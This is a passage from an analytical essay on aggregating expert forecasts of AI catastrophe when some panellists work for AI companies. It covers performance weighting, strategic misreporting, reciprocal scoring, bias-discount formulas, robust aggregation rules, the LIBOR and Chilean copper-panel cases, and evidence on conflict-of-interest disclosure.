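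*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found the same problem in three social science studies, whose 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In its simulations, a calibration test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. An unexpected breakthrough could make a whole panel of AI forecasters fail in this way, and the organiser would then give most of the weight to whoever had happened to expect it.

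One response is to keep the weights close to equal until the records are longer. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes a method for panels with limited histories that gives less weight to people who have poor records or whose current forecasts are far from the consensus. Reducing weight for distance from the consensus is a poor fit for insiders. An employee who has seen the unreleased model and therefore says 95% when everyone else says 30% would lose weight just when their forecast was most valuable.

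Panellists' ratings of each other can't replace a track record. Colson and Cooke report that these ratings correlate with experience and publications but not with actual performance.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Even a long record may cover the wrong subject. Cooke's method requires test questions closely related to the targets. In the Great Lakes study, the test questions were about fish catches and spending on sport fishing in 2006, and the targets included the same quantities in 2025. Colson and Cooke warn that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance within an expert's field. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 depends heavily on human behaviour, and they warn that nobody may have predictive expertise about such outcomes.

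Researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they set performance weights using some test questions and check them against others. Passing that check, even in every study, doesn't show whether the weights help with the target questions. On AI, the only direct evidence is the tournament's near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, which gives no reason to prefer accurate forecasters' views on extinction.

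An organiser can apply track-record weights only to the part of the question that the records cover. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe was 5% if AI progress was rapid and 1% if it was slow. Suppose that forecasters with good records on AI capabilities, many of them insiders, put the chance of rapid progress at 60%, while the whole panel's mean is 30%. The organiser could take the 60% from the first group and the two conditional risks from everyone, weighted equally. The pooled risk would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%, compared with 2.2% using the whole panel's 30%. Insiders' skill at forecasting capabilities would then give them no extra weight in estimating how dangerous those capabilities are.

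### Honest only where it counts

Someone who wants to influence the catastrophe forecast has a good reason to be honest on every other question. Accurate benchmark forecasts increase a forecaster's weight, and that weight also applies to the catastrophe question, which nobody will score in time to catch a dishonest answer.

Suppose the five insiders on the regulator's panel of 20 forecast benchmarks so well that each gets twice an outsider's weight, or 40% between them. If they report their true estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the weighted mean is 5.8%. If all five instead report 0.1%, it falls to 3.5%, whereas the same reports under equal weights would give 4.3%. A better record therefore lets insiders distort the forecast more, and if the classical model gave one insider all the weight, that insider could set the forecast alone.

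Scoring rules reward honesty only on questions that resolve, so they give no protection here. Slides from the Good Judgment Project describe contribution weights as robust to dishonest forecasters, but that can apply only to dishonesty that shows up in the scores.

Breaking the catastrophe question into steps does not solve the problem either. Assume that any AI catastrophe would begin with a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people. Suppose an insider believes that there is a 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050 and an 8% chance of a catastrophe. The insider must then believe that, if the smaller disaster happens, the chance of a catastrophe is about 13%. The insider can honestly report the 62%, which may be scored within a few years, but report 0.16% instead of 13%. Together, the two reported figures imply a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and they are consistent with each other, so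 comparing them would not reveal the false report.

Motivated belief can produce the same pattern even if insiders aren't forecasting strategically. Engineers regularly correct their beliefs about capabilities using benchmark results, but they have no similar check on a comforting belief about extinction.

### Reciprocal scoring

When a question won't resolve in time, forecasters can be scored against other forecasters' answers instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict other forecasters' answers and scored them on how close they came. The 2022 tournament used the same idea for its long-run questions. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an essay on the method, explains why it might produce accurate forecasts. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to aim for the truth too.

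Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is encouraging, but people who forecast a checkable event can all look for the same evidence. When they forecast extinction, they may have little evidence except each other's opinions.

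The method rewards insiders for predicting what others will say. If an insider believes the chance of catastrophe is 8% but expects the other team's median to be 3%, the insider does best by reporting 3%. The employee who has seen the unreleased model likewise does best by reporting 30% if the other team knows nothing about it. Insiders graded this way would give the organiser their guesses about outsiders' opinions, and the organiser could learn those opinions more easily by asking the outsiders.

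Reciprocal scoring penalises misreporting within days. If the other team's median is 5.5%, an insider who reports 0.1% loses 0.0029 points under a squared-error score, or about $3 at $1,000 a point. That is tiny, but the organiser can pay more per point. Scoring the difference in log-odds would also penalise the report much more heavily, because 0.1% and 5.5% are far apart on that scale.

A bloc with a stake in the result could still exploit the method. If insiders made up more than half of each team and all reported 0.1%, both medians would be 0.1% and every insider would get a perfect score. Outsiders who reported their real views would lose money.

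A smaller bloc can also change what outsiders report if they expect it to act. On the regulator's panel, five insiders who report 0.1% lower the median from 5.5% to 4.0%. Suppose the organiser grades everyone on predicting the median of a similar panel. Outsiders who foresee the bloc's tactic will report 4.0% whatever they believe. With 15 forecasts of 4.0% and five of 0.1%, the panel's mean is 3.0%, compared with 4.3% when the same bloc reported 0.1% but outsiders reported their own beliefs.

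The organiser can prevent this by grading everyone against a team that contains no insiders and that the people being graded cannot contact. To keep the insiders' knowledge, the organiser could have them present their evidence to two separate teams of outsiders, then score each team on how well it predicts the other's median. The outsiders would have a reason to use convincing evidence, because they would expect the other team to use it too. They would have the same reason to follow a misleading presentation that both teams were likely to believe.

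## Discounting insiders who have no track record

An organiser with no useful scores for insiders can still include their forecasts in the pool at a lower weight. The organiser has to set the size of the discount by judgement, but a formula from economic forecasting shows what that judgement depends on.

### The best weight

Suppose the organiser averages the insiders' and outsiders' forecasts separately, then weights the insiders' average by w and the outsiders' average by 1 − w. Let A be the mean squared error of the insiders' average, which equals its noise variance plus its squared bias, and let B be the same for the outsiders' average. Let C be the mean product of the two averages' errors, which is positive if the groups tend to err in the same direction and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions.

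The pool's error is w times the insiders' error plus 1 − w times the outsiders' error. Squaring this and averaging gives the pool's mean squared error:

w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C.

The slope of this expression as w changes is 2wA − 2(1 − w)B + 2(1 − 2w)C. The error is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

w = (B − C)/(A + B − 2C).

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of forecasts. It assumes the forecasts are unbiased, but the formula still gives the best weight for biased ones if A and B include the squared bias.

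For example, in units where the outsiders' error, B, is 1, insiders who know more might have a noise variance of only 0.25 but a bias of 1, which makes A equal to 1.25. If the outsiders are unbiased and the two groups' noise is independent, C is zero. The best weight for the insiders is then 1/2.25, or 0.44, and the pooled error falls from 1 to 0.56. With a bias of 3, A is 9.25, the best weight is 0.10 and the pooled error is 0.90, so even these badly biased insiders improve the pool slightly.

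If C is zero and the organiser gives the two groups equal weight, the pooled error is (A + B)/4, which is worse than excluding the insiders once A exceeds 3B. When A equals 3B, the best weight for the insiders is 0.25, which is also the share that five insiders have on a panel of 20 when everyone counts equally. On the regulator's panel, a discount therefore makes sense only if the insiders' squared error is more than three times the outsiders'. Each insider should count 2.4 times as much as an outsider with a bias of 1, and about a third as much with a bias of 3.

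The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights can change a lot when one kind of error is worse than the other. A regulator who considers it worse to underestimate the risk of a catastrophe would give less weight to a group that seems to underestimate that risk.

### When the weight reaches zero

If C is zero, the weight on insiders shrinks as their errors grow but stays above zero. It falls to zero only when C is as large as B. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) finds that whether combining two unbiased forecasts helps depends on the correlation between their errors. For instance, if the insiders' typical error is twice the outsiders', the best weight on insiders falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5.

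Insiders can deserve no weight when they know nothing that outsiders don't. Suppose the insiders' forecast always equals the outsiders' forecast plus a fixed bias. The groups then share every other error, so C equals B and the insiders' weight is zero. A shareholder who reads the same news as everyone else and hopes for light regulation is close to this case. If C is larger than B, the formula gives insiders a negative weight, which moves the pool away from their forecast. An organiser with no past data has no sound basis for doing that and should use zero instead.

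Opposite biases have the reverse effect. The outsiders' squared error is 1 in every row of the table, but in four of the rows a bias of 0.8 in one direction or the other accounts for 0.64 of it.

| Insiders' bias | Outsiders' bias | C | Best weight for insiders | Pooled error at best weight | Pooled error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.56 |
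| +1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| +3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| +3 | +0.8 | +2.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.76 |

If outsiders expect AI progress to be too slow and insiders expect it to be too fast, each group's error offsets part of the other's. Insiders with a bias of 3 then deserve more than twice the weight they would get beside unbiased outsiders, and the pooled error falls from 0.90 to 0.23. (Opposite biases move the best weight towards one half, so they would lower it if insiders were the more accurate group.)

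Outsiders have mostly predicted slower progress in AI capabilities than occurred, and company leaders slightly faster progress, which favours giving the leaders some weight. The industry staff who answered LEAP's surveys forecast much like everyone else, so their errors probably overlap with the outsiders', and adding their forecasts would help less. Nobody knows whether insiders' or outsiders' forecasts of catastrophe are too high or too low.

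### Choosing a weight by guesswork

An organiser who has no track record for the insiders has to guess A, B and C, and some wrong guesses increase the error more than others. Suppose the organiser assumes a bias of 1 and gives the insiders a weight of 0.44. If their bias is really 3, the pooled error is 2.14, more than twice the outsiders' error alone. If the organiser instead assumes a bias of 3 when it is really 1, the pooled error is 0.83, which is well above the achievable 0.56 but still lower than the error from excluding the insiders.

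If the groups' errors are unrelated, giving insiders a weight of w beats excluding them as long as A is less than (2 − w)/w times B. The limit is 7 times the outsiders' squared error for a weight of 25%, and 19 times for a weight of 10%. An organiser who is confident that insiders know something extra, but has little idea how biased they are, can therefore give them a small weight at little risk. The risk is greater if both groups make the same mistakes. If C is half of B, the limit for a weight of 10% falls from 19 to 10 times B.

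An organiser who can't decide between two values of the bias can average the values of A they produce. If biases of 1 and 3 seem equally likely, that average is 5.25, and the formula gives a weight of 0.16.

There is also a case for keeping the weights equal. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) describes equal weights as "often very challenging to beat", even with past data to learn from. In the table, equal weights do almost as well as the best ones whenever the insiders' bias is 1, but much worse when it is 3, so the case for a discount depends on having good reason to expect a large bias.

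### Subtracting a bias or reducing a weight

When the organiser knows the size and direction of a bias, subtracting it works better than discounting the forecasts. In the example with a bias of 3, subtracting 3 from the insiders' number leaves only their noise variance of 0.25. Their best weight rises from 0.10 to 0.80, and the pooled error falls from 0.90 to 0.20. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the same order of steps in Bates and Granger's work, which first corrects any average bias and then gives more weight to the forecasts with smaller errors. With enough past outcomes, a regression can estimate the correction and the weights together.

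Reducing insiders' weight is right when the organiser expects a large bias but can't tell its direction. If biases of +3 and −3 are equally likely, the best correction is zero, but the squared bias is 9 either way, so the insiders' weight should still be 0.10.

Most real cases lie in between, so the organiser should subtract the best estimate of the bias and discount for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the bias is probably about 3, with a standard deviation of 1. After subtracting 3, the insiders' squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so they should get a weight of 0.44.

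An organiser who wants to correct insiders' forecasts for bias needs to estimate that bias. On a question about catastrophe, the organiser sees only the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, and some of that gap may reflect what insiders know rather than bias. Subtracting the whole gap would make the insiders' number equal to the outsiders', which is the same as excluding them.

### Exaggerating to offset the discount

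The strongest objection to a discount is that a strategic insider can cancel it. To move a weighted average by an amount d, a forecaster with weight w has to shift their report by d/w. Suppose an insider on the regulator's panel believes the risk is 8% and wants to lower the mean by 0.2 percentage points. With one-twentieth of the weight, the insider has to report 4%. If the organiser halves that weight, the insider can report 0% and have the same effect.

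The discount therefore reduces the influence of honest insiders, who don't adjust their reports, but not that of strategic ones. It works better against motivated belief, because people who don't realise they are biased have no reason to exaggerate to offset it. If the five insiders sincerely hold estimates half as high as the evidence supports, cutting their joint weight from 25% to 10% raises the panel's mean from 5.05% to 5.5%, close to the 5.8% it would be without the bias.

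A bound on reports limits how far insiders can exaggerate. Nobody can report less than 0%, so when the mean is already small, insiders who want to lower it can report only a few percentage points below it. If all five insiders report 0.1% with a joint weight of 10%, the mean is 5.2%, still above the 5% trigger. They would need a joint weight of more than about 13% to pull it below 5%.

Insiders can raise the mean much further than they can lower it. If the trigger were 10% and the insiders wanted stricter rules, they could reach it by all reporting 23% if their joint weight were 25%, or 48% if it were 10%. A discounted mean therefore protects the regulator much better against insiders who understate the risk than against those who overstate it.

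Extreme enough forecasts can move a log-odds average any distance up or down. At full weight, five insiders reporting 0.1% lower it to 1.9%. With a joint weight of 10%, they could get the same result by reporting 0.00026%, or about one in 390,000. An organiser who discounts insiders in a log-odds average therefore also needs to set a minimum and maximum permitted forecast.

Keeping the weights secret would make exaggeration harder to plan, but then readers couldn't check how the organiser arrived at the published number.

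### Caps, medians and trimmed means

A cap limits how much an insider's forecast can move the mean. The organiser could, for example, treat any insider's forecast more than two percentage points from the outsiders' median as if it were exactly two points away. The outsiders' median on the regulator's panel is 5%, so insiders' forecasts would count as at least 3% and at most 7%. If the insiders were honest, the panel's mean would be 5.75% with the cap and 5.8% without it. If all five reported 0.1%, the mean would be 5.05% instead of 4.3%, and if all five reported 30%, it would be 6.05% instead of 11.8%.

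A cap does the most harm when an insider has the most to contribute. In the earlier benchmark example, the same cap would count the employee's 95% as 32%, lowering the panel's mean from 33% to 30.1%.

The median limits exaggeration without a cap, because a report affects it only by being above or below the middle. On the regulator's panel, five reports of 3% lower it to 4.0%, just as five reports of 0.1% do. Voting theorists have proved that if each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to some preferred number, their best strategy under the median is to report that number. This removes the reason to exaggerate but doesn't make forecasters honest, because an insider who believes 8% and wants the regulator to see 2% does best by reporting 2%.

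Discounting insiders still reduces their influence on a median, because they can't offset the discount by exaggerating. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half the total. If each insider on the regulator's panel counts half as much as an outsider, the weighted median is 5% when the insiders are honest or all report 0.1%, and 6% when they all report 30%.

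Trimmed means give less protection than they seem to. Suppose the organiser drops the five highest and five lowest of the 20 forecasts and averages the other ten. If the insiders report honestly, the result is 5.5%. If all five insiders report 0.1%, the rule drops all their forecasts, but the result still falls to 4.0%. The false reports are now the five lowest, so the rule keeps low outsider forecasts that it would otherwise have dropped. It also still drops the five highest forecasts, all of them honest. Excluding the five insiders by name would have given a mean of 5.7%. Trimming is more useful when the organiser doesn't know who has an interest, since it needs no list of insiders.

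### Theory on dishonest experts

Trimming has some theoretical support. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a panel in which some members are honest and others can report anything. The dishonest members know the true answer, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. The organiser knows how many members are dishonest, but not which ones or what they want. Guo and Kong looked for the pooling rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the rule's expected error and that of an ideal organiser who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to each other and to the truth.

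If the organiser measures error by absolute distance from the truth, and at most k members are dishonest, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. For squared error, the best rule has a similar shape, flat at each end with a straight slope in between. In a test that combined the outputs of several image classifiers, the rules derived from the theory beat simple averaging and majority voting, especially under squared error.

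Regret depends on the share of panel members who are dishonest, not their number, so a larger panel helps only if it lowers that share. Under absolute error, the extra regret they cause grows roughly in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share. If all the insiders are dishonest, this expression is 0.5 for the regulator's panel, which has five, and 0.07 for LEAP, where 20 of the 339 experts are employees of leading companies.

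The theorem covers a simpler task than forecasting a catastrophe. Each expert reports only "high" or "low", all honest experts are equally accurate, and the share of dishonest members must stay below a limit that depends on how informative their evidence is. With 20 experts and k set at five, the rule would give a probability of zero whenever five or fewer reported "high", which is a dangerous way to treat a minority warning about extinction. For wider ranges of reports and evidence, Guo and Kong found that even a small group of dishonest experts can seriously damage the pooled forecast. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) lists their paper among recent attempts to allow for experts who misreport or reason badly.

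### The LIBOR scandal

Banks had the chance every working day to exploit the trimmed mean used to calculate LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate), a set of interest rates. LIBOR determined payments on contracts worth at least $300 trillion, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Panels of six to 18 banks reported what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the reports and averaged the rest. The banks knew their own borrowing costs better than anyone, but they also held contracts whose value depended on the result.

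CFTC (2012), an order by the US derivatives regulator against Barclays, describes two kinds of false report. From 2005, the bank's traders asked, sometimes daily, the staff who submitted its rates to change them to make the traders' positions more profitable. The direction depended on the positions, so no fixed correction could have removed the error. From August 2007 to early 2009, senior managers told the staff to submit low rates because a high one might suggest that Barclays was in trouble. Barclays believed that other banks were also reporting rates that were too low, and trimming can't correct an error that most of a panel shares.

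*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) explains how a bank could move the result even when the calculation dropped its report. On 29 June 2012, seven banks submitted a three-month rate for Australian dollars, and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the other five. If the bank with the lowest rate had instead matched the highest, the calculation would have dropped a report of 3.99% and used one of 4.03% in its place. The average would have risen by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points).

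They repeated this exercise with daily data from January 2005 to June 2012, each time raising the lowest one, two or three reports to the level of the highest. The table shows the average change in basis points. Euribor is a similar rate for loans in euros, and its calculation dropped only the top and bottom 15%.

| Rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | One bank, trimmed mean | Three banks, trimmed mean | Three banks, median |
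|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 | more than 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

These estimates cover only what banks could have done. For US dollars, trimming cut one bank's influence from 0.74 to 0.45 basis points, but that still left a large incentive to misreport. Deutsche Bank had calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million from a change of one basis point, so 0.45 basis points would have been worth about €31 million. The median did better than the trimmed mean on the two larger panels and worse on the smallest, where three banks made up nearly half the panel. Picking one of the central reports at random, an idea HM Treasury had raised, did not reduce the average effect and made the results more volatile.

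Eisl and colleagues concluded that it was almost impossible to prove manipulation from the reports alone, because each bank's position in the ranking changed so much from day to day. Investigators relied on emails and phone calls instead. An organiser who collects forecasts of AI catastrophe once a year has much less data and no access to the forecasters' emails.

Proving dishonesty is difficult even with the emails. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders for conspiring to manipulate LIBOR and Euribor. The judges held that a bank's report was an opinion, often chosen from a range of legitimate answers, and that a commercial motive did not automatically make it dishonest, which was a question for the juries. They added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict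 one of the traders, Tom Hayes. An AI company employee who considers anything from 3% to 8% a reasonable forecast could similarly choose 3% to avoid a 5% trigger without stating a number they disbelieve.

To tie LIBOR submissions to facts, the plan in the Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published* required banks to support them with evidence of relevant transactions. But the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that economists in Amsterdam and Berlin concluded that groups of banks could still collude after the reforms. LIBOR ended in 2023, according to IFR. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no transactions to show, so the evidence requirement has no close equivalent for them.

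HM Treasury made another proposal, which would be easier to apply to forecasting. It suggested going back to an older question that asked banks about the borrowing costs of a typical leading bank instead of their own, so that a high answer wouldn't embarrass the bank that gave it. A forecasting panel could ask insiders about the whole AI industry and publish their answers without names. That would remove the motive to protect an employer's reputation, but not the motive to avoid regulation.

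### Chile's copper price panel

Chile also uses a trimmed mean to estimate the long-run price of copper. Its government earns a lot from copper and bases its spending limit partly on this estimate, so a higher estimate lets it spend more. Under a decree in the Diario Oficial (2026), the estimate comes from independent experts outside the finance ministry, and the ministry has to use a published method.

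Dipres, the government's budget office, published the results for the 2027 budget in its minutes, *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026). Twenty-four experts forecast the copper price for each year from 2027 to 2036. The office averaged each expert's ten figures, then dropped the highest average (631.0 US cents a pound) and the lowest (414.7). The mean of the other 22 was 537.3 cents, which the office rounded to 537.

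The choice of rule hardly mattered. The plain mean of all 24 forecasts is 536 cents, the median is 532, and dropping a quarter at each end, as LIBOR's calculation did, gives 534. The estimates would have differed much more if some experts had misreported. If the lowest forecaster had said 2,000 cents, Chile's rule would have dropped that figure and the estimate would have risen by only about 8 cents. If the two lowest had both said 2,000, the rule would have dropped only one, and the estimate would have risen by 77 cents to 614. With the median, the same two false reports would have raised the estimate by about 15 cents, to 547.

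Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts protects Chile against a single wild forecast but not against two experts who coordinate. The other safeguards matter more. The experts serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and they have to explain their forecasts in writing. Dipres publishes the forecasts and explanations without names, so anyone could see an absurd figure but not who submitted it.

Chile has also limited what an interested party can tell the panel. In July 2025, on the advice of the country's independent fiscal council, the government did not schedule time for the experts to consult Cochilco, the state copper commission. The Ministerio de Hacienda (2025) said this was to avoid possible bias in the estimates, though four Cochilco staff members still attended the panel's opening session.

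## Reporting insiders and outsiders separately

Exclusion, track-record weights and discounts all produce one number, so the organiser has to decide how far to trust insiders. Separate reporting gives readers a figure for each group and leaves that decision to them.

Disclosing conflicts of interest gives readers less information than reporting the two groups separately. An organiser who only discloses them publishes one pooled figure with a note that, for example, five of the 20 panellists work for AI companies. If all five insiders on the regulator's panel report 0.1%, the pooled median is 4.0%, and readers can't work out what it would have been without those five. Separate reporting shows them 0.1% for the insiders and 5% for the outsiders.

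### The case for two figures

Without past scores, any weight the organiser chooses is partly a guess. Reporting the two groups separately avoids that choice. A reader who knows each group's mean can combine the two means using any weight. Readers can't combine medians in this way, so the organiser should publish means as well.

Reporting the groups separately also shows the size of the gap between them. The concerned and sceptical groups in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, described earlier, ended at 20% and 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, and a reader who saw only that number would not know how much the forecasters disagreed. If the organiser repeats the survey, changes in the gap can help show which of the causes discussed earlier produced it.

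A gap can also arise by chance. The outsiders' forecasts on the regulator's panel have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the insiders' forecasts vary as much, the standard error of the difference between the mean of five forecasts and the mean of 15 is 3 × √(1/5 + 1/15), or about 1.5 points. If the insiders report half of what they believe, their mean is 3% and the outsiders' is 5.7%. That gap of 2.7 points is less than twice the standard error, so readers couldn't be confident that it reflected more than chance.

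### What panels publish and what they leave out

LEAP already reports some groups separately. For the smaller AI-driven disaster discussed earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute published separate medians for the public (35%), experts and superforecasters, but none for insiders. Murphy and colleagues give separate medians for people from industry, but only about a quarter of that group worked for leading AI companies.

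A more useful table for the regulator's panel might look like this. The details of recruitment are invented.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 5 of 40 invited | 15 of 30 invited |
| Employers | Frontier AI companies | 7 at universities, 4 at think tanks, 4 independent forecasters |
| Median | 6% | 5% |
| Mean | 6% | 5.7% |
| Middle half of forecasts | 5% to 7% | 3.5% to 7.5% |
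| Survey dates | 1–14 June | 1–14 June |

The number of people who answered matters more than the size of the panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 57 of the panel's 76 industry professionals. If staff at leading companies responded at the same rate, only 15 of the 20 on the panel took part.

The dates matter because a survey can become outdated within days. LEAP's risk survey, which asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, closed on 10 June 2026. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released the models, but panellists who answered a week later might have given different forecasts.

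Readers also need the exact question forecasters answered. Murphy and colleagues' panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose rapid AI progress as the description in 2030. The average prediction was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. The institute later corrected the wording.

For forecasts of quantities, a table should show each forecaster's uncertainty as well as the disagreement among forecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the total variation in LEAP's forecasts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, but gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%. Yes-or-no questions don't need a separate measure of uncertainty, because a probability already expresses it.

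### Whether readers discount correctly

Leaving the weights to readers helps only if readers choose sensible ones. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how people use advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The 147 participants, all students, acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

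Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the estimators whose advisers benefited from high guesses read a note about that incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosure |
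|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4, but the gap between their suggestions and the advisees' guesses grew by only about $2.50, which was not a statistically significant increase.

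The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure.

A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but they still overestimated the prices by about $39,000 and earned over a third less than estimators who received no disclosure. Learning the true prices of earlier houses did not noticeably help them.

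In 2019 Sunita Sah of Cornell University repeated a house-price experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on how accurate the estimators were or how much they discounted the advice, though across the two studies combined, estimators earned less with disclosure.

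Not every experiment finds that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without it. Their advisers didn't expect listeners to react strongly to disclosure and didn't consider deception more acceptable after it, so neither proposed explanation applied. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Readers have no such clear sign when an AI company engineer sincerely puts the risk at 3%.

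Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, suggests that professional norms explain some of the conflict. In her studies of working advisers, disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was to put profit first. Nobody has run such an experiment with AI company staff, who could see a forecasting panel as either a public duty or a chance to defend their employer.

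Readers of a forecasting report are in a better position than the estimators were, because they can compare the insiders' figure with the outsiders', whereas each estimator had one adviser and a brief look at a jar. Readers also face less social pressure. In an experiment that Sah describes, 84% of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser personally disclosed a conflict of interest, apparently because refusing felt awkward, but only 52% followed it when a third party disclosed the conflict.

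Labelling a forecast "AI company employees" could still increase its influence, because readers may take the label as a sign of expertise. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon who explained two treatments for prostate cancer. Men who heard the surgeon admit a bias towards surgery trusted his expertise more, and 74% of them chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who heard no admission.

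People also respond surprisingly little to an adviser's apparent quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards advice from advisers who seemed poor and 48% of the way when the advisers seemed good. A reader who starts at 5%, regards the insiders as poor advisers and moves 32% of the way towards their figure of 0.1% ends up at 3.4%, which is below the regulator's trigger.

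Readers may also be overconfident about correcting for bias. Lab Manager's *Study* reports that disclosing authors' conflicts of interest did not change peer reviewers' recommendations, although most of the reviewers strongly believed they could correct for such conflicts. One of the researchers pointed out that nobody had told the reviewers how to do this. An organiser can at least show readers what the forecast would be with insiders at several weights.

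### How investors treat conflicted analysts

Investors have to make the same kind of correction when they read stock analysts' recommendations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared how large and small investors on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to recommendations issued between 1994 and 2001. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and left out those in between. For each group, they measured whether buyers or sellers started more of the trades than usual on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day.

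Over a slightly longer period, fewer than 5% of analysts' recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell", so an investor should assume that most recommendations are more positive than the analyst's real opinion.

| Recommendation from an unaffiliated analyst | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
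| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors in effect read each recommendation as one level lower than stated, while small investors took it literally. Large investors also reacted less favourably to "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations when the analyst was affiliated, but small investors did not.

Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that can't explain why they took all analysts' recommendations literally. They also paid no special attention to analysts at firms that never underwrote shares, who were easy to identify and whose recommendations were the least inflated. Following affiliated analysts literally for a year returned 17.8% less than the market, while following unaffiliated analysts returned 4.5% less.

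Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, since an institution can split a large order into small ones, but the contrast is still good evidence that some readers correct for a known bias and others don't. A regulator's staff may resemble institutional investors more than the public does. However, institutions could learn how far to discount analysts by watching share prices, and regulators have no comparable record for catastrophe forecasts.

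### Acting on two figures

A regulator that publishes two forecasts still has to decide whether to impose the new requirements. It could act only if both groups' medians reach the trigger, act if either does, or let the outsiders decide and treat the insiders as advisers. It could also start a review when the groups are far apart. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050 reached the 5% trigger but the superforecasters' did not, so a regulator would have acted if it needed only one group to reach the trigger, but not if it needed both.

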